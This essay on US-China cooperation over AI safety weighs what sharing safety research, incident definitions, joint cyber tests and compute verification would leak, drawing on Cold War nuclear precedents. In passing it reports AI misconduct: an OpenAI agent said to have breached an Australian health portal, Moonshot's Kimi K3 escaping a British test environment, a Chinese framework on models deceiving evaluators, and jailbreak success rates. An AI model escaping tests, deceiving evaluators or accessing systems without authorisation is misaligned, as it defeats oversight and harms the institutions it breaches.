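The main reason to hesitate over sharing technical safety work is that it may also improve a rival's AI capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that score highly on those predictions. Developers can use the method to make a model refuse requests for bomb recipes, but it doesn't restrict which preferences they can train for. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that raters could as easily reward Communist Party ideology as freedom and equality. They could also reward well-organised battle plans. A country that shares an improvement to the method may therefore help its rival build better offensive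 systems, as *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) notes.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar side effect, because anyone who learns a better way to draw out a model's abilities gets a more capable model without having to train one. Testers want to know the most a model can do, since a skilled criminal may get more out of it than an ordinary user does. They therefore try different instructions, give the model tools and let it make many attempts, which is called elicitation. Researchers found early on that language models do much better on many tasks when the user tells them to "think step by step". Evaluators find the technique valuable, and according to Bucknall and colleagues some developers now build it into the standing instructions of their models.

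Developers can also reuse the test itself to train a model. A cyber test may include a program that checks whether the model's attack worked. If a developer runs that program during training and rewards each success, the model gets better at attacking. RAND warns about this kind of reuse.

Even quite abstract safety research can help a rival develop AI. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally, largely to find out whether it is safe to use, but a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. RAND notes that these designs are no safer, and that they help developers who are short of computing hardware, such as Chinese developers under American export controls.

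Some technical topics have smaller side effects. Guest and Williams suggest anomaly detection, which looks for signs that a system is behaving hazardously, and methods to stop a system from seeking excessive influence. They also suggest multi-agent safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm when they interact, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 financial "flash crash". Cooperation is particularly important here because the systems may belong to different countries. But Guest and Williams admit that many technical safety findings would help a rival at least somewhat.

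### Defining an AI incident together

Suppose American and Chinese engineers try to agree on what counts as an AI incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that their governments have already agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had not publicly explained when one side should alert the other.

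In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo thought one likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

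Taken as complete definitions, these would cover very different incidents. Chan's would exclude a website break-in that did no lasting damage, while Triolo's would include it if the website was American or Chinese. Triolo's would exclude the breach of an Australian government health portal, which Australia says an OpenAI agent carried out. Neither would probably cover the escape of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from a British test environment, though American and Chinese safety researchers would want to know about it.

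Writing the definition carries little of the four risks, because nobody has to explain how a model works, though a partner might argue for wording that leaves out its own most likely failures. More of the risk comes later, when governments use the definition. For example, a report that a model broke into a bank reveals that the model can do this and that the bank's defences failed.

The engineers can reduce these risks by working from public cases. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, so each side could classify the same published cases separately and then discuss any disagreements. The reporting form could cover what happened, when and to whom, and leave out the model's design. Without technical details, however, the form may help the other government recognise an accident but not prevent the next one.

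A definition also has little effect unless companies have to report incidents to their own government, which Triolo considers a first step. China has more experience with mandatory reporting. By early 2025, its three sets of AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting, and RAND thought the United States could learn from how they had worked.

### Testing cyber capabilities together

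A joint test of whether a model can break into computer networks is much harder to share. In its most open form, American and Chinese testers would work side by side on the same models, using their best elicitation techniques and realistic copies of the networks they worry about. All four risks would be serious. Developers everywhere would have a demanding new test to train for. The side that was weaker at elicitation would learn from the other. The copied networks would reveal which weaknesses each government knows about, and each side's staff would have access to the other's models and testing systems.

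Keeping the testers apart would be safer. Each country could test its own models on the same public tasks, such as exploiting flaws that software companies have already repaired. The two could then exchange their results but not their methods. Open-source testing software would help them run the tasks in the same way. A government that did not want to reveal how capable its models are could report only whether each one had passed an agreed threshold.

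Leaving out the methods makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks with ordinary instructions and 60 with good elicitation. A country that reports 20 may be describing its test accurately, but its partner could badly underestimate what a criminal could do with the model. Public tasks can also inflate the score, because the model may have seen the answers in training. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure test environments that keep the test data private. If these prove reliable, the two sides could use unpublished tasks.

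*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (QOSHE, 2026), reposted from Foreign Affairs, similarly proposes that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to get past a model's safety controls, but keep specific tactics to themselves. On biological risks, it suggests they could discuss laboratory security and harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones, without revealing how experts get a model to help. They could also work together on safeguards outside the model, such as content filters, but not on anything that requires access to its inner workings.

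### Verifying computing use

Two governments might one day agree to declare every training run above 10^25 operations, a threshold that American investment rules already use. They would then need to check how much computing a data centre had done. If 10,000 chips each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^25 in about 29 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips and how long they ran can calculate the most training they could have done. But if the chips ran for 90 days and the owner declares a single 20-day run, the inspector also needs evidence that the chips spent the other 70 days on something else, such as answering customers' questions.

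Measuring computing use does not improve a model, and the two sides can agree beforehand on exactly what a device will report. The greater worry is that building a device into a chip may require the designer to reveal how the chip works, and that inspectors may see more of a data centre than they need to. The same exposure makes AI hard to monitor in general. A partner could also plant a backdoor that makes devices report low numbers while its own data centres run at full speed.

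To make backdoors harder to hide, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools as open source and offering bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. A would-be cheat could also study the published design, but a check that relies on secrecy would not last long anyway. Open source helps less with hardware, because the installed device may differ from the published design and its owner can tamper with it later. Some researchers have proposed devices that do not depend on the design of the chips they monitor, so the chip designer would have less to reveal. This work is at an early stage, and governments might still need spot checks of chip shipments in case the devices fail.

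Researchers could do much of the early work without inspecting anyone, by testing prototypes on ordinary commercial chips. If the governments later wanted an agreement, they would have a tested method, though they would still have to decide whether to let monitors in.

### A rule for comparing projects

An illustrative rule can help to compare projects like these. Let *p* be the chance that the partner will exploit the work, *S* the safety benefit if it does not, and *L* the loss if it does. The expected value of cooperating is (1 − *p*)*S* − *pL*, which is positive when

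*p* < *S*/(*S* + *L*).

Suppose *S* is 1 for three projects, and two American officials disagree about China. One thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China will exploit any joint work. The other holds the single-intent view and puts the chance at 70 per cent.

| Loss if exploited (*L*) | Cooperate if *p* is below | Official who puts *p* at 0.3 | Official who puts *p* at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
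| 4 | 0.2 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1 | 0.5 | Cooperates | Refuses |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The officials' disagreement about Chinese intentions changes their decisions only on the project in the middle row. Both would refuse the project that leaks a lot and accept the one that leaks little, so they do not need to agree about the rival's intent to approve low-leakage projects. If engineers can redesign a project to cut *L* from 4 to 0.25, they may achieve more than further argument about what Beijing wants. But the redesign may also reduce the benefit. If *S* fell to 0.5 because the partners exchanged results without methods, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.67, and the more suspicious official would refuse.

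The rule treats *p* as fixed, although a partner is more likely to exploit work that offers more to steal. It also assumes that exploitation destroys the safety benefit, but a shared incident form might prevent accidents even if the rival's intelligence service studied every report. If the benefit survives, cooperation is worthwhile whenever *pL* is less than *S*, which is always true in the bottom row.

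Averages are a poor guide when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. A rival may also learn something important by combining several disclosures that are harmless on their own, and a government that assesses each project separately will miss this. *S* should include only what the government could not achieve alone or with allies, which may be much less than the project's total value. Nobody can measure *S* or *L* precisely, so the rule is most useful for showing where two people disagree.

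### Choosing topics for unofficial talks

Experts often explore such projects before governments do, in track II dialogues, which are talks between people who do not formally represent their governments. Because governments can disown the participants' proposals, the participants are free to try out ideas. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes one such dialogue, which Brookings and Tsinghua University have kept going for seven years on "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Both sides worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological weapons or hacking.

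Guest and Williams choose topics for these talks by asking whether discussing them would spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems already are. Participants can avoid most of this risk by keeping to public information. They can compare national regulations, describe what they have learned from outside audits, discuss published research on AI accidents, or try to agree on red lines for all developers. They can also discuss how to keep dangerous AI from third parties while sharing the benefits of AI.

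Even discussion of a safe topic can reveal sensitive information. If a participant mentions that a laboratory has begun testing for a particular dangerous ability, others may infer that its models are close to having it. They may infer the same, rightly or wrongly, from a sudden increase in security. A rival could use such information to target a weakness or prepare against a strength. It is less clear whether these disclosures would also speed up an AI race. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and a newer one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

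RAND is more cautious about technical topics and suggests that the United States may do better to keep to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Officials could compare the two countries' risk frameworks and their experience of running safety institutes. They would also get to know their counterparts, which might make technical cooperation possible later. Earlier contacts helped Washington share permissive action links, a type of lock for nuclear weapons, with Moscow. Keeping to these subjects would prevent many leaks, but it would also exclude verification research, which Bucknall and colleagues consider nearly as safe as protocols. Risk management also depends on technical tests, because a promise to stop work when a model becomes too dangerous means little if the two countries measure danger differently.

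Daniel Castro takes a more permissive view in an article for China Daily. According to a summary by ITIF, an American think tank, he argues that the two countries could cooperate on research, incident reporting and red-team tests without adopting the same laws.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. It found close agreement on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how AI systems work, moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing, and weak agreement on privacy and legal liability. The two countries also measured danger differently. One Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under content security, along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused more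 on whether a model made a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than an internet search would. A model might pass a test based on one of these ideas and fail a test based on the other.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments discuss tests relevant to national security, and that standards bodies work on the reliability of commercial products. Their evidence is now dated, because they collected the documents in April 2024 and the Trump administration has since rescinded the Biden order, one of the most important American documents in the set. They classified the passages by discussion and did not formally measure how often the researchers agreed.

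Chinese views on dangerous capabilities have moved closer to American ones since then. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a draft standard but later removed the reference. The same committee has now published a framework that names models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the framework is guidance and does not require laboratories to admit independent evaluators.

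A topic may be politically difficult even if working on it leaks little sensitive information. Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from track II and AI safety work to rate twelve topics for government talks (*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

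Thirteen people are too few for precise conclusions, and Kimmel found them through professional contacts and referrals. The former officials were all American, so their ratings reflect what they expect of Beijing and may not match what Beijing would accept.

### Objections to sharing safety work

Making AI more reliable also makes AI weapons better. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster and more dangerously. If Chinese commanders trusted their AI systems more, they might use them in more weapons. If a safety technique halves a system's failure rate but the armed forces then use the system four times as often, the number of failures doubles, and some may happen during a crisis.

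One reply is that China's researchers would soon discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly accepts this, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. A better reply is that the objection applies mainly to techniques that make a system more dependable in use. Nobody makes a missile more accurate by agreeing on an incident form or measuring a data centre's computing. (Even non-technical cooperation may have some of this effect, as RAND acknowledges, if better risk management makes commanders more confident.)

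Sharing a technique that does improve reliability could increase the danger if a rival army is waiting for more reliable systems before using AI. If the army will use AI anyway, the technique also makes its opponents safer, because the software is less likely to mistake an airliner for a bomber. Outsiders rarely know which case applies, and that is a good reason to leave these techniques until last.

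Critics also argue that a rival can use cooperation as cover. Kimmel reports their worry that Beijing would use talks to delay change, and adds that either government might want to look responsible or have something to announce at a summit while doing nothing. Shared wording could also hide a disagreement. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may also mean protecting China's technology from foreign threats. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the agreement was short-lived and impossible to enforce, since neither trusted the other to judge the purpose of a theft.

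This is a good objection to vague declarations, but it is weaker against a project with a deadline and a product that both sides can examine, such as a set of classified incidents or a working measuring device. If the partner contributes nothing, the other government can stop. It will have lost some time and perhaps given its rival some good publicity. It does not have to relax export controls in return, and Kimmel would keep those in the separate economic talks.

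The most important risks are often the most sensitive to discuss, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Weapons risks came near the top of Kimmel's list, but testing for them requires the knowledge that governments most want to protect. Guest and Williams concede that experts would have more productive discussions if they could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. Governments can avoid part of the problem by discussing how to run a test, or reporting that a model failed it, without giving details. Some subjects, such as the weaknesses of a country's nuclear command system, would be too risky to share however the exchange was designed, so each government will have to work on them alone or with allies.

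But some serious weaknesses are publicly known. According to the article QOSHE reposted, American government research found that common jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from a DeepSeek model 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Chinese and American researchers could work on defences against these known methods without revealing new ones. Better defences in Chinese models would protect people in both countries, mainly from careless or unskilled users, because a more skilled user can download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove the defences.

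## What earlier rivals managed to keep separate

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons to use against each other, yet they cooperated on some of the work of controlling them. The United States later tried something similar with China, with much less success. These cases are few, but they show what governments could keep separate from military competition when the stakes were very high.

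### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft, and visiting members of Congress found the weapons poorly guarded. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains a proposal by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, for a crash programme to fit PALs to these weapons.

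The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were little more than combination locks. In later ones, a coded switch interrupts the circuit that arms the weapon and disables itself after a few wrong guesses. A thief who could try one code every five seconds would get through all 10,000 settings of a four-digit lock in about 14 hours. Against a six-digit switch that allows ten guesses, his chance of success would be 1 in 100,000.

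The United States had almost as much reason as the Soviet Union to want locks on Soviet missiles, because a missile fired by a rogue officer would probably have been aimed at the United States. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American programme for such locks, called permissive action links (PALs), at an arms control symposium in Michigan. The United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who note that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. It is less clear how much American advice influenced the later Soviet locks.

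The United States refused to help China with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, where his hosts asked for help with PALs. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. This was a weak argument, because the treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted. The Clinton administration turned down another Chinese request in the 1990s, fearing that an answer would reveal too much about American warheads. By then, Los Alamos scientists suspected that Russia had already helped China.

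The treaty was a more serious obstacle in Pakistan's case, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that militants might seize a Pakistani weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, training and other help for Pakistan, but had not supplied PALs. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might include a secret way to disable their weapons. According to RAND, American policymakers worried that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it might keep them closer to readiness, which would increase the overall danger.

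### Simple and complex safety devices

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes these differences mainly to the complexity of the technology. An engineer can describe a simple device in general terms, and the other side can build its own. A complex device depends on know-how that is hard to write down, so experts from both countries have to work on it together, which may expose how their weapons work. Governments will accept this risk only if their scientists already know and trust each other.

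Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan in the 2000s. The Soviet Union needed only the general idea of an early permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. By the 1990s the technology was much more complex, but American and Russian weapons scientists had worked together and could cooperate on it. The United States had less contact with China, and even less with Pakistan.

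This history is awkward for RAND's view that earlier contacts helped Washington to share PALs with Moscow. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories first had the chance to meet and work together in 1988, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a quarter of a century after the Americans described their locks. Looser contacts existed in 1962, notably the Pugwash conferences on arms control. Still, the dates fit Ding's version better, since simple devices seem to need much less prior contact than complex ones. (With so few cases, other explanations are possible. In the 1990s Russia was also poor and in turmoil, which gave Washington an unusually strong reason to help.)

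Chinese warheads show why complex safety measures are hard to share. In 1994 Los Alamos scientists concluded that China kept its weapons safe mostly through careful handling. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosive around its core produces no significant nuclear yield. The Chinese warheads did not seem to meet this standard or to use explosives that resist fire and shock. Fixing either problem means changing the warhead's design, so an adviser would need to know that design and probably draw on experience with American ones.

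Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that China's last series of nuclear tests led to lighter and smaller warheads as well as safer ones. An October 1994 test demonstrated principles that later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile, and a July 1996 test demonstrated safer explosives. Anyone who had helped with the safety work would have found it hard to avoid helping to improve the warheads' performance too.

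An agreed form for reporting AI incidents resembles an early permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon, because each side can use it without seeing the other's systems. Joint testing of a model's most dangerous abilities is more like redesigning a warhead. Some AI methods fit neither comparison. Telling a model to reason step by step is easy to explain, but it also makes the model more capable. By contrast, a PAL doesn't increase a bomb's explosive power, so a simple explanation of one could be shared safely. Anyone deciding whether to share an AI method has to ask separately whether it is easy to explain and whether it would improve the rival's existing systems.

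### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet government preferred to record seismic waves at a distance, while the Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, in which technicians bury a cable close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses show how quickly it shortens. Distances in such an explosion grow with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb eight times as powerful produces the same pattern of shock at twice the distance.

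CORRTEX required foreign technicians to work next to a nuclear device on a secret test site. In 1987 American and Soviet weapons specialists met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two governments then agreed to try out the methods on two real explosions. By June 1988, 34 American technicians were working at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, while Soviet scientists prepared in Nevada. The US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk, according to a caption in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. Both teams measured an American explosion on 17 August and a Soviet one on 14 September.

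On the day of the second test, the White House declared CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). This was partly a bargaining position, because in the same statement it urged the Soviet Union to accept the method for routine use. But the experiment did help the two sides agree on verification, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

The subject was narrow enough to protect most secrets, because the teams compared only estimates of the yield, and a yield reveals little about how a bomb works. They could also check each other's methods on the same explosion, which is more convincing than exchanging reports.

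Civilian scientists had begun earlier. In 1987 a private project by Soviet and American scientists found that instruments could detect high-frequency seismic waves from at least 400 miles away in Kazakhstan but only about 250 miles away in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. The project's co-director, Thomas Cochran, concluded that the Soviet Union would find it harder than the United States to monitor a complete test ban. Both governments could therefore learn about this practical problem before they had to negotiate over it.

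Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, later said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, more than any monitoring procedure. Participants tend to remember such projects fondly, but these contacts did prove useful after the Soviet Union collapsed, when American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for more than a decade to secure Russia's nuclear materials.

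### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, hoped to build a similar programme with China. His history is the fullest account of the attempt, though he is also defending his own laboratory and policy.

Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, at first mainly for basic physics and energy research. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material. Contact with China's weapons programme came largely through Yang Fujia, a Fudan University physicist whose links to the programme were not widely known. Both sides were also collecting intelligence. Of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990, two were weapons scientists and three had ties to intelligence analysis, which their Chinese hosts knew.

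In 1994 the State Department approved an exchange programme between the weapons laboratories. Hecker wanted it to include basic science and weapons safety, but the department limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, which did not require anyone to discuss warhead design. Officials from six agencies supervised every contact. The most important event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, in which experts showed Chinese officials how to combine guards, sensors and accounting methods to prevent theft.

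The Americans had chosen a narrow, safe topic that mattered little to the people they most wanted to know. Hecker learned this in 2004, when Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related tasks. Hu's colleagues were much more interested in basic science.

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave American intelligence officers in Taiwan documents showing that China had detailed information on the W-88, a modern submarine-launched warhead, and some information on six others. In October 1998 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox, which was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads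 and could use it in its next missiles. The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos in March 1999, and two days later it became public that the laboratory had dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the head of US intelligence and found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, which had probably sped up some of its work. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons. Scholars at Stanford found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, although Hecker considers his security violations egregious. The satellite companies Loral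 and Hughes paid fines of $14 million and $32 million over the rocket affair, which was unrelated to the laboratory exchanges.

Espionage took place, but nobody has shown that the exchange programme was the source. The programme is an unlikely source because its workshops began in 1996 and the informant came forward in 1995, though the earlier visits are harder to rule out.

Hecker's own account contains a better argument against the exchanges than the Cox Report does. He thinks Chinese visitors mostly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and linked experiments to computer models. He also thinks the Chinese weapons laboratory later reorganised itself on the American model. If he is right, China's weapons programme gained from contacts that exposed no secrets. Much of this learning probably came through university study, so ending the laboratory exchanges would have done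 little to stop it.

The programme ended anyway. China broke off contact with the American nuclear laboratories, and American officials and members of Congress discouraged any renewal. When the Bush administration tried to restart it, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that the past exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu explained that the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, because many people in China now believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.

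Work with China's civilian nuclear institute resumed, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Unofficial talks continued too. A Stanford programme on nuclear terrorism and related dangers ran from 2014 to 2020 (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). In July 2026 experts met near Beijing at a nuclear security centre the two governments opened together ten years earlier. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host the meeting, strategic competition has derailed official work on the subject.

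The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese weapons programme. China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's, mainly on science relevant to weapons, which the Americans had tried to avoid.

### A legal ban in space

In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA, the American space agency, from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorises it. The law makes no attempt to separate civilian from military cooperation. Representative Frank Wolf, after whom it is named, objected to the Chinese military's role in the space programme and to Beijing's human rights record. Later versions allow an exception if NASA certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no officials responsible for human rights abuses.

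The ban was sometimes applied more widely than its text required. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference about planets around other stars, and several Western scientists announced a boycott. NASA then admitted that this was a mistake, because the law does not cover multilateral meetings.

Some exchange of safety information continued. In 2021 NASA confirmed that it was sharing orbital data with China and other operators of spacecraft around Mars to prevent collisions. For years, messages about spacecraft orbiting Earth went mostly from NASA to China. Alvin Drew of NASA told a congress in Sydney in October 2025 that the Chinese space agency had just warned NASA of a possible collision for the first time and had offered to move its own satellite.

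A collision warning needs only a few lines of data about where a satellite will be. Rescuing another country's astronauts may require spacecraft that can dock with each other, which takes years of joint engineering. American and Soviet engineers did this work for the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, during the Cold War. NASA and China could hardly begin it under the present law. The ban stopped much of the preparation for an emergency while leaving the simplest warnings in place. It is much harder to say whether the ban slowed China, which has since built its own space station.

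### Conditions for separation

| Case | Could experts share it without exposing designs? | Earlier contact between experts | Political support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early PALs, Soviet Union** | Yes | Limited | Yes | Shared |
| **PALs, China** | Less easily as PALs grew complex | Limited at first | No | Refused |
| **Joint Verification Experiment** | Mostly | Some, mainly outside the weapons laboratories | Yes, from both leaders | Treaty in force |
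| **US-China laboratory programme** | Yes, for protecting materials | Considerable | Lost in 1999 | Ended |
| **Space safety since 2011** | Yes, for orbital data | Some | Restricted by law | Simple warnings only |

A simple device or a narrowly defined subject made each exchange less risky, and prior contact helped when the work was more difficult. But the Chinese laboratory programme had both a narrow subject and years of contact, and it still collapsed when it lost political support. The Jeremiah panel had urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before giving them up, but Congress paid little attention. A technically safe project can therefore end because of an unrelated scandal. It helps if officials record in advance what the partners will share and what each side gains, because in 1999 the programme's defenders had to argue this after the accusations had appeared.

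These cases may make separation look easier than it is. Historians can study what governments shared, but governments probably dropped many other proposals in private. The United States was also ahead of China in nuclear technology during all their exchanges, and a government that is less sure of its lead may share less.

The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is who owns the technology. Nuclear weapons laboratories work for governments, so a president could decide to describe a weapon lock to the Soviet Union, and no American company lost customers when the Soviets built one. An AI laboratory may regard a safety method as a commercial advantage, or it may publish the method before any official has considered whether to share it. A government can require its companies to take part in some projects, but it will often need their engineers to explain the technology, and presidential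 support alone would not persuade a company to teach a foreign competitor.

AI also changes much faster. The 150-kiloton limit still meant the same thing when scientists tested ways to verify it 14 years later. Suppose two governments agree to declare every training run above 10^25 operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could match the ability the limit was meant to catch with about 1.25 × 10^24 operations, without having to declare the run. After 14 years, it would need only about 6 × 10^20.

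Custody also differs between nuclear weapons and AI models. Armed forces keep warheads under guard, and the permissive action links (PALs) that lock them stay in place, but a skilled user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining a copy.

AI cooperation starts from a better position in one respect, because American and Chinese safety researchers already work together, whereas weapons scientists in 1962 had barely met. But AI tests and thresholds need revising every year or so, so the results of a single experiment like the one in 1988 would soon be out of date. The experts would have to keep meeting through elections, spy scandals and trade disputes, which the American and Chinese nuclear laboratories failed to do.

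## How the US-China talks have divided safety, trade and military questions

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since May 2024. Diplomats ran the first meeting, but trade negotiators have since taken over much of the work. The two militaries discuss crisis communication separately.

| Date and place | Who led | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2024, Geneva** | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | A meeting on AI alone |
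| **November 2024, Lima** | Presidents Biden and Xi | A summit, with AI tied to nuclear weapons |
| **May 2026, Beijing** | Presidents Trump and Xi | A state visit |
| **September 2026, United States** | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice Premier He Lifeng | Trade consultations |
| **September 2026, Washington** | Trump and Xi | A state visit |
| **November 2026, Shenzhen** | Trump and Xi | The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit |

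### The nuclear statement

In Geneva the delegations discussed AI risks and international governance. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, so the trade dispute came up even at a meeting devoted to AI. The two sides held no second round while Biden was president.

Biden and Xi produced one result, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account included the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

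Summaries often make the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons sound broader than it was. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao describes a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control, but the presidents mentioned only the decision to use them. Their wording allows both armed forces to use AI to watch for missile launches, sort intelligence or recommend a response. A president who ordered a strike because of an AI system's false alarm would still have complied with the statement. It also doesn't cover conventional weapons or include any way to check compliance.

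Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests that experts divide nuclear decisions into steps and look for the risks at each one, which would fill much of the gap. He would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle.

### Trade negotiators take over

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth became the first defence secretary to accompany a president to China. He talked to China's defence minister, Dong Jun, at the state banquet, but the two do not seem to have met separately. Washington has long avoided suggesting that China's defence minister is the right counterpart for the US defence secretary, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS.

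Trade officials already had counterparts and a schedule. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). It was the first under that mechanism, but the two sides had already held AI talks in Geneva. Bessent had focused on creating the channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

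The presidents then met in Washington, and each government published a list of results. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), put tariffs and the trade mechanism fifth, and an AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also included the dialogue and the channel. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted extracts that place them under a heading on making the world safer, apart from the new boards for trade and investment. Both governments therefore presented AI safety as its own subject, although trade negotiators had prepared the agreement.

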